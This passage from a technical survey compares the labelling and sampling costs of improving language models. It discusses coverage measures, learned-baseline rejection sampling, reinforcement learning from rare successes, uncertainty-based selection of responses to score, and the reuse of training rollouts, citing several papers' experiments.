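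| | Foster and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | *Self-Improvement in Language Models* |
|---|---|---|---|
| New feedback | T_data scores | none | none |
| One call returns | a response and its features | a response, its log-probability and its score from the reward model | a response and its probability |
| Coverage | largest ratio over prompts and responses | average ratio for one prompt | average over prompts of 1/π_ref(y*(x) \| x) |
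| Poor coverage costs | sampling calls | final quality, and calls | sampling calls |

The last row depends on whether the algorithm can check its target. With a reward oracle, it can score a rare response once it has drawn it, so the only difficulty is drawing it. In sharpening, the target is the model's most likely response, and the model's own probabilities measure likelihood exactly. Coverage therefore affects only the number of calls, but the theory does not guarantee that the most likely response is correct. With a fixed reward model, drawing rare responses does not remove the reward model's errors on those responses.

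Theorem 2.1 doesn't carry over unchanged to the other two settings, because a call there returns log-probabilities.

### Using fewer calls per response

Other research takes the reward model as given and tries to sample from the KL-regularised optimum with fewer calls. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for diffusion models, which start from noise or masked text and refine it in many random steps. One call, or proposal, is one such step by the pre-trained model.

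As with token-by-token generation, an algorithm can use a value to steer each step. Here the value is the logarithm of the average of exp(reward/α) over the ways the process might finish, where α is the strength of the KL penalty. Ordinary rejection sampling accepts a proposal with probability exp(value − B), where B is an upper bound on all values. If B is 10 but every continuation of the current draft has a value between 1 and 2, the sampler accepts only about one proposal in 3,000 to 8,000, even though the proposals are nearly equally good.

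The method of Madhow and colleagues replaces B with a learned baseline that depends on the current draft. With a baseline of 2, the sampler accepts at least 37 per cent of these proposals and still selects them in the same proportions, because only the ratios of the acceptance probabilities matter. Proposals whose values exceed the baseline are selected too rarely, as in ordinary rejection sampling when M is too small. Training sets the baseline so that values exceed it in at most a chosen share of cases.

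Madhow and colleagues ran the language test on LLaDA, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. They used a single prompt, which asked for a three-sentence story whose sentences start with A, B and C. Each correct first letter earned a third of the reward.

| Method | Proposals per response | Average reward | Perfect stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 32 | 0.77 | 52% |
| Best-of-2 | 64 | 0.89 | 75% |
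| Learned baselines, α = 0.3 | 38.7 | 0.89 | 74% |
| Learned baselines, α = 0.1 | 51 | 0.92 | 82% |
| Rejection sampling, α = 0.1 | 403 | 0.92 | 83% |

Learned baselines used 20 per cent fewer proposals than Best-of-2 at α = 0.1 and 40 per cent fewer at α = 0.3, though the average reward was very slightly lower at the higher value. No method could have saved more than 50 per cent, because a single unguided response takes 32 proposals, half as many as Best-of-2. The test is also weak evidence about poor coverage, because the model wrote a perfect story in more than half of its unguided attempts. On a synthetic two-dimensional problem with a rarer target, the method used about 5.5 proposals per step, compared with 40 for Best-of-N at similar quality.

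These counts exclude the samples used to train the value estimate and the baselines. If that training took a million proposals, saving 13 proposals per response at α = 0.1 would offset it after about 77,000 responses. In the theoretical guarantee, the number of training samples grows exponentially with the largest reward divided by α, so training can require very many samples when the KL penalty is weak.

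## What do experiments with language models show about the two costs?

Most of the bounds so far contain C_cov, the largest ratio of the optimal policy's probabilities to the base policy's. Nobody can compute it for a real language model, and a worst-case bound may not describe an ordinary task. Experiments can test the weaker claim that a model with better coverage is easier to improve. They can also measure how much less feedback an algorithm needs when it chooses its queries, and how many extra responses it samples to choose them.

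### A measure of coverage that depends on the number of attempts

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure coverage by a share instead of a maximum, so a single rare prompt has little effect. Their coverage profile compares the base policy with a policy π that one would like to match:

Cov_N = the probability that π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) ≥ N, for a random prompt x and a response y drawn from π.

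Low values of the profile are good. In the example with one good answer and β = 0.1, the profile is 0.957, the optimal policy's probability of the good answer, for every N from 1 to 957, and zero for larger N.

N is the number of responses drawn for each prompt. For tasks where each response is either right or wrong, Chen and colleagues prove that Best-of-N falls short of π by an amount of order Cov_N, up to logarithmic factors in N. With a perfect checker, the success rate of Best-of-N equals Pass@N, the share of prompts for which at least one of the N responses is right.

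Developers usually judge a pre-trained model by its cross-entropy, the loss that pre-training minimises. Apart from a constant, this is the KL divergence between the training data and the model, which is the average of log(π/π_ref) when π is the data distribution. The coverage profile describes the upper tail of the same logarithm, so it can rank models differently from cross-entropy. Suppose each prompt has one right response, and the data contain only right responses. Model A always gives the right response on 99% of prompts and gives it with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰ on the other 1%. Model B always gives it on 80% of prompts and gives it with probability 1/20 on the other 20%.

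| | KL divergence | Cov_10 | Pass@10 | Cov_100 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.999 |

Model B has the lower divergence but does worse with ten attempts and better with 100. The profile's ranking of the models changes to match these results. The divergence is a single number, so its ranking is the same for any number of attempts.

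A low divergence guarantees some coverage, because Cov_N is at most KL/log(N/e). Solving this bound for N gives about exp(KL/ε) draws for a shortfall of ε. For Model B and ε = 0.05, that is about 160,000 draws, although 28 are enough.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the divergence or the coverage profile better predicts Pass@N by recording all three at many checkpoints while training models on a graph reasoning task. The divergence fell throughout training, but coverage sometimes got worse. The two measures predicted Pass@N about equally well for small N. For larger N, the profile was the better predictor, and the checkpoint with the lowest divergence was not the best one to choose.

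The absolute differences are small. In the 2026 conference version of *The Coverage Principle*, the largest N plotted is 12, and the axis for Pass@12 runs only from about 0.96 to 1. A second experiment on the same task gives a clearer contrast. When the problem length rose from 8 to 16 to 24, the final divergence grew in proportion to the length, while the profile at N = 16 stayed the same.

Rare responses explain much of this. Suppose a certain response makes up one in 10,000 of the data and a model trains on 1,000 examples. With probability 0.90, the response never appears in training, and a model that copies the observed frequencies gives it probability zero. The divergence is then infinite, but the profile is only 0.0001 for every N from 2 up, because the missing response makes up only that fraction of the data. Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the profile for models fitted by maximum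 likelihood in general. Unlike standard bounds on the divergence, it does not depend explicitly on response length.

Outside controlled tasks, the profile is no easier to compute than C_cov, since it requires the probability that the data distribution gives each response. Distillation is an exception, because the data come from a teacher model whose probabilities are available. Pass@k for a large k is a practical substitute, but Qu (2026) warns in *Primitives and Paths* that a model can reach a short answer by accident if it has enough attempts. Answers on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 63 per cent chance of finding the right one within 1,000 attempts.

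### Reinforcement learning from a rare success

Best-of-N only selects among responses that the model already gives, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model during training, so its first few successes can make later ones more common. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested how much the outcome depends on the model's starting probability of success. They trained models from Alibaba's Qwen family to produce the line from *Forrest Gump* about a box of chocolates. A response that contained the exact line earned a reward, reduced if there was extra text, and any other response earned zero. Each model started either as released or after fine-tuning on film quotations, a fifth of which were the target line. The table gives the share of 10,000 responses that contained the line.

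| Model | As released: before | after | Fine-tuned: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |

Clay and colleagues report that Qwen2-7B, which started out producing the line about 3.5 per cent of the time, learned it, while Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about 0.5 per cent, "failed entirely". According to their table, though, the smaller model ended up producing the line about twenty times as often as before.

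The comparison is also confounded because Qwen2-7B has four times as many parameters as Qwen3-1.7B and belongs to an earlier generation of the Qwen family. The length of training matters too, since Qwen2-7B spent about 40 steps on a plateau before it improved. If that wait grows in proportion to the rarity of the line, Qwen3-1.7B would need about 290 steps, and a shorter run would look like a failure.

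Comparing each model with its own fine-tuned version removes the differences in size and generation. Qwen3-1.7B reached 98.7 per cent when it started at 14 per cent, and Qwen2-1.5B reached 92.5 per cent when it started at 8 per cent. Size alone doesn't decide the outcome, because Qwen3-8B, the largest of the four, learned nothing as released. With zero hits in 10,000 responses, the true probability is probably below about 3 in 10,000. These results suggest that the starting probability matters, although fine-tuning may change other things too. They don't show where any threshold lies, because no model was tested at several starting points between 0.5 and 8 per cent.

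A single threshold for all tasks seems unlikely. In a second test, Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one AIME problem, which is to count the integer pairs (x, y) between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. Before training, the model solved it in 3.92 per cent of attempts, slightly more than the 3.52 per cent at which Qwen2-7B had learned the film quotation. After training with a reward only for the right answer, it solved the problem in 10.2 per cent of attempts. Each figure comes from 128 attempts, so successes rose from about 5 to 13.

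The nonzero starting probabilities are not especially low by the standards of the earlier bounds. A response with probability 0.48 per cent appears about once in 208 draws, and an algorithm that recognised it could then imitate it. The failures are therefore better evidence about ordinary policy gradient methods, which take small steps and learn little from a batch without successes, than about how many sampling calls the task requires.

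### Going beyond what the base model readily samples

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can give a model new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable, and Qu summarises the evidence on both sides. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models when each got one attempt per problem, but that the base models often caught up when both got many. Yuan and colleagues (2025) first taught models individual functions, such as f and g, and then found that reinforcement learning could teach them the combination f(g(x)), which they had withheld from the earlier training.

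Clay and colleagues argue that the limit comes from all-or-nothing rewards, and they repeated their tests with partial credit. For the film quotation, they took the edit distance between the model's text and the target line, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. They divided it by the length of the longer text and subtracted the result from one to get the reward. Qwen3-1.7B then reached 48.8 per cent, up from 10.0 per cent.

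For the AIME problem, a 32-billion-parameter model graded each solution for five milestones, such as finding the right factors and applying the limits on x and y. Later milestones earned more, up to a total of 0.6 for all five. The right answer, 117, earned 1, and the answer 118, which counts the pair (0, 0) twice, earned 0.6. With these rewards, the trained model's success rate rose from 3.92 to 92.2 per cent, and some of its solutions differed in approach from the reference solution.

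This is consistent with the framework of two costs. Partial credit makes the answer to each reward query more informative, as the mediocre response did when it pointed towards the hidden one, though each query still takes the same resources. The policy can then improve in steps that are each fairly likely, rather than only after it produces a complete solution.

But the experiments do not fully support the claim that partial credit can teach behaviour with practically no support in the base model. In both successful cases, the model started with a small but measurable probability of producing the behaviour. The released version of Qwen3-8B never produced the quotation, and it remained at zero even after training with partial credit. A version of the AIME model that Clay and colleagues had trained to avoid the right answer also remained at zero, although its average reward rose to about 0.6,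 the total value of the five milestones. The AIME experiment also used only one problem, with a grading scheme written for it, and the model was both trained and tested on that problem.

Being able to perform each part of a solution may not be enough either. Qu trained three small models on synthetic tasks that require several skills in sequence. Some checkpoints performed every skill reliably but didn't improve under reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution during training. After a modest amount of supervised training on combining the skills, they began to produce complete solutions, and reinforcement learning then led to large gains. A few worked examples may therefore save many sampling calls for a developer whose checker only accepts or rejects.

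### Does choosing what to score save feedback?

SpannerSampling uses the features of unscored responses to choose which ones to send to the reward oracle. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) tested a simplified version of this idea on language models in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*. For each question, they drew a large pool of responses and used a selection rule to set the order in which a checker would see them.

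The rule describes each response by a feature vector h, which is the model's last hidden state averaged over all tokens and compressed to 512 numbers. It picks the first response at random. After that, it always picks the response with the largest value of

hᵀΣ⁻¹h, where Σ = I + (the sum of h hᵀ over the responses already picked).

This is the squared uncertainty from SpannerSampling, applied to single responses instead of pairs and without a threshold.

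The baseline picked responses from the same pool at random. Tuyls and colleagues counted the checks each method needed to find a right answer. If a pool of N responses contains c right ones, random picking needs (N + 1)/(c + 1) checks on average, or about 100 for a pool of 6,400 with 63 right ones.

With Qwen-2.5-14b-Instruct, the selection rule improved this count by over 50 per cent on GSM8K, MATH, Python programming and the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24. On the hardest Game of 24 questions, the Phi-4 model needed a third as many checks. Weaker models gained nothing or did worse, presumably because their hidden states contain less information about what makes two solutions different. The rule also failed on pools drawn at a high temperature, which makes the model's choices more random, because incoherent responses look novel too.

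These savings in checks require many extra draws. The pool contained 6,400 responses per question for the four tasks above and 8,192 for AIME 2025, regardless of how many the checker evaluated. In the case with 63 right answers, halving the number of checks from 100 to 50 would take 6,300 extra draws, or 126 per check saved. If the pool contained a single right answer, halving would save about 1,600 checks for about 3,200 extra draws, or two per check saved. Selection is therefore most worthwhile on hard questions, as long as the pool contains a right answer.

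The largest reduction in checks came from protein design, where a real check means laboratory work. Tuyls and colleagues drew 2,048 protein sequences at each of several lengths and counted a sequence as plausible if two computed quality scores were above 0.8. Random picking needed 240.3 checks on average to find a plausible sequence, and the selection rule needed 6.7, about 36 times fewer. The rule used roughly 306 draws per check. Random picking would have needed only about 240 draws, one per check, so the rule used about 1,800 extra draws to avoid 234 checks, or about eight per check avoided. However, the quality scores were a substitute for laboratory results, and nobody made or tested the proteins.

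Tuyls and colleagues also used the measure of novelty in training. They started with GRPO, a standard method that draws a group of responses to each prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average, and added a small bonus for responses that differ from the rest of the group. Here the algorithm drew eight responses per prompt and scored all eight, so it drew no extra responses and did not directly save feedback. Each training step took 1.37 times as long because the model processed the finished responses once more to obtain their features.

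After training with the bonus, Qwen-2.5-7b-Instruct solved as many of the 30 AIME 2024 problems with 80 attempts as the GRPO version did with 256. With many attempts, the GRPO version also did worse than the untrained model, and the bonus prevented this loss. Responses from the model trained with the bonus were less likely under the base model, which suggests that training moved it somewhat beyond what the base model readily samples, though unlikely responses can also just be odd. The training gave no bonus on prompts where all eight responses were wrong, because such bonuses had hurt performance, so the method still depended on occasional correct responses. The AIME 2024 problems were used both to choose the checkpoint and to test it.

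### Fewer labels for a nine-billion-parameter model

The tenfold saving in labels that Asghari and colleagues report is the strongest experimental evidence that a language model can learn from much less feedback. Their method trains a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and works on 64 prompts at a time:

1. For each prompt, the model draws 16 responses, which form 120 possible pairs.
2. An ensemble of 100 small networks predicts which response in each pair a rater would prefer. The method sends the rater the pair on which the predictions vary most.
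3. The rater's choices update the reward model.
4. The model draws 16 responses to each of 64 further prompts. The updated reward model scores them, and the language model trains on these as well as on the first set.

In one example, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. Comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." gives the ensemble little information because the two answers mean the same thing. The ensemble's prediction is much less certain for "positive" against "Neutral", so a rater's choice between those two is informative.

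The method draws 32 responses in total for every comparison and shows the rater two of them. At 20,000 comparisons, it draws about 640,000 responses. The offline baseline needs 200,000 comparisons to reach the same performance. It draws 400,000 responses for those comparisons and, if its policy training covers the same number of prompts, another 400,000 for training. The new method therefore appears to save labels without drawing more responses overall, because it needs far fewer prompts.

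The new method also learns as it goes, so it is less clear how much of the saving comes from choosing the pairs. A fairer control is the online baseline, which draws the same 32 responses but picks the two for the rater at random. Asghari and colleagues report that this baseline also did much better than the offline method, and that choosing pairs by uncertainty gave a further large gain. Stable training also contributed. Earlier online methods tended to collapse after some number of batches, and adding a small positive constant to each training signal prevented this.

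A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained on real human preferences, made the choices and evaluated the final models on 1,000 held-out prompts, all in place of human raters. Real raters may be less consistent and may disagree with one another in ways a single simulator doesn't reproduce.

By extending fitted curves, Asghari and colleagues also project that their method would match, with a million labels, what the offline method achieves with a billion. This thousandfold gain is much weaker evidence than the tenfold gain, because a billion labels is 5,000 times as many as the 200,000 training prompts in the experiments.

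| Experiment | Responses drawn | Responses judged | Drawn per response judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuyls and colleagues, proteins | 2,048 per length | 6.7 on average | about 306 |
| Tuyls and colleagues, training with a bonus | 8 per prompt | 8 | 1 |
| Asghari and colleagues | 32 per comparison | 2 | 16 |

### Which cost is larger

Whether extra draws are worth the labels they save depends on prices. If a reward query costs c_r and a sampling call costs c_s, then

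total cost = c_r · T_data + c_s · T_comp.

For illustration, let a human label cost $1 and a response $0.001. In the example with one good answer, 957 labels then cost $957, while 183,000 responses, the most that the rejection sampler can use for one response from the optimal policy, cost $183. Compare an algorithm that draws and scores 957 responses with one that draws 183,000 and scores two:

| Price of a label | Price of a response | 957 draws, 957 labels | 183,000 draws, 2 labels |
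|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.001 | $958 | $185 |
| $0.0001 | $0.001 | $1.05 | $183 |
| $1 | $0.01 | $967 | $1,832 |

The second algorithm is much cheaper than the first when humans provide the labels and responses are short. The first becomes cheaper if an automatic checker replaces the humans at a hundredth of a cent per label, or if each response costs ten times as much, for example because it is ten times as long. The two algorithms cost the same when one label costs as much as about 191 responses.

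The same calculation applies to the experiments. For the proteins, choosing what to check saves money if a check costs more than about eight draws, which any laboratory test surely does. If the comparison of draws above is right, the method of Asghari and colleagues saves money at any prices, because it needs both fewer rater comparisons and fewer draws. At $1 per rater comparison and $0.001 per draw, it would cost about $20,600, against about $200,800 for the offline baseline, with nearly all of the money going to the raters in both cases. SpannerSampling's guarantee is far from showing a saving, since the 10¹³ draws it allows at the parameter values used earlier would cost $10 billion.

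For mathematics and code, where a program compares answers or runs tests, sampling usually takes more computing than feedback. Saving reward queries then achieves little, and the useful algorithms find good responses in fewer draws. But automatic feedback can also require significant computing. In the AIME experiment of Clay and colleagues, the grader had more than four times as many parameters as the model it graded, so checking a solution took significant computing even though reading a response takes less than writing one.

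Like T_comp, the formula leaves out work between calls, such as the extra processing that made each step of Tuyls and colleagues' method take 37 per cent longer. It also leaves out time spent waiting for feedback. A developer can draw thousands of responses in parallel, but human raters may take days, and a method that changes its questions after every 64 answers needs raters who are always available.

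### Finding good responses and learning from them

When an automatic checker makes feedback cheap, most of the remaining cost comes from generating responses. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked how much of a training run is needed once it is over. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems for 1,000 steps and kept every rollout (a response generated during training). At 4,096 rollouts per step, the run produced about 4.1 million, which would cost about $4,100 at $0.001 each. Human labels at $1 each would have cost about $4.1 million.

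They then trained the base model to imitate the saved responses, both right and wrong, without any rewards. When they made one update per batch, in the original order, the new model's learning curve closely followed that of the original run. The average gap was between 0.2 and 1.1 percentage points on four benchmarks, one of them from a separate run on logic puzzles.

Sheng and colleagues repeatedly trained the base model on only the last batch, 0.1 per cent of the responses, and brought it to within one percentage point of the fully trained model on each of three benchmarks. On the logic puzzles, imitating the last batch reduced the gap between the two models from 71.9 points to 0.9, and imitating the whole archive reduced it to 0.3. A smaller model from another family, SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, needed more batches on school mathematics. Training it on the last batch, or even the last five,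 left a gap of at least 3.0 points, and training it on the last 50 reduced the gap to 0.9.

The last batches matter most because the model takes on the abilities of whichever policy generated the responses it is currently learning from. When Sheng and colleagues replayed the archive backwards, accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from about 57 to 70 per cent within 100 updates, close to the original run's final result. It then fell back to 57 per cent as the model imitated earlier and earlier batches.

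Repeating the original reinforcement learning updates on the saved responses worked much worse, and accuracy fell almost to zero within 100 steps. Those updates subtract the average reward for the prompt from each reward. This doesn't change the expected update when a model learns from its own responses, but with responses from another policy, it pushes the model away from that policy. A small initial difference therefore keeps growing, whereas imitation reduces it.

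The last batch is useful because it comes from a policy that took the other 999 batches to find, so the result does not mean that the original run could have managed with 0.1 per cent of the sampling. The batch consists of calls to the strong oracle with a parameter that the algorithm could not have specified at the start. The result fits the lower bound of Foster and colleagues, in which finding the good response takes a lot of computation and learning from it afterwards takes little. It also gives some practical support to their imitation step.

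The responses produced by one model's search can be reused to train another model. Sheng and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3-0.6B-Base on the larger model's saved responses. On two mathematics benchmarks, it did about as well as a copy trained on fresh samples from the larger model's final version, even when it saw only the last batch of saved responses. On two harder benchmarks, training on only the last batch gave slightly worse results than training on fresh samples when the model had many attempts per problem.
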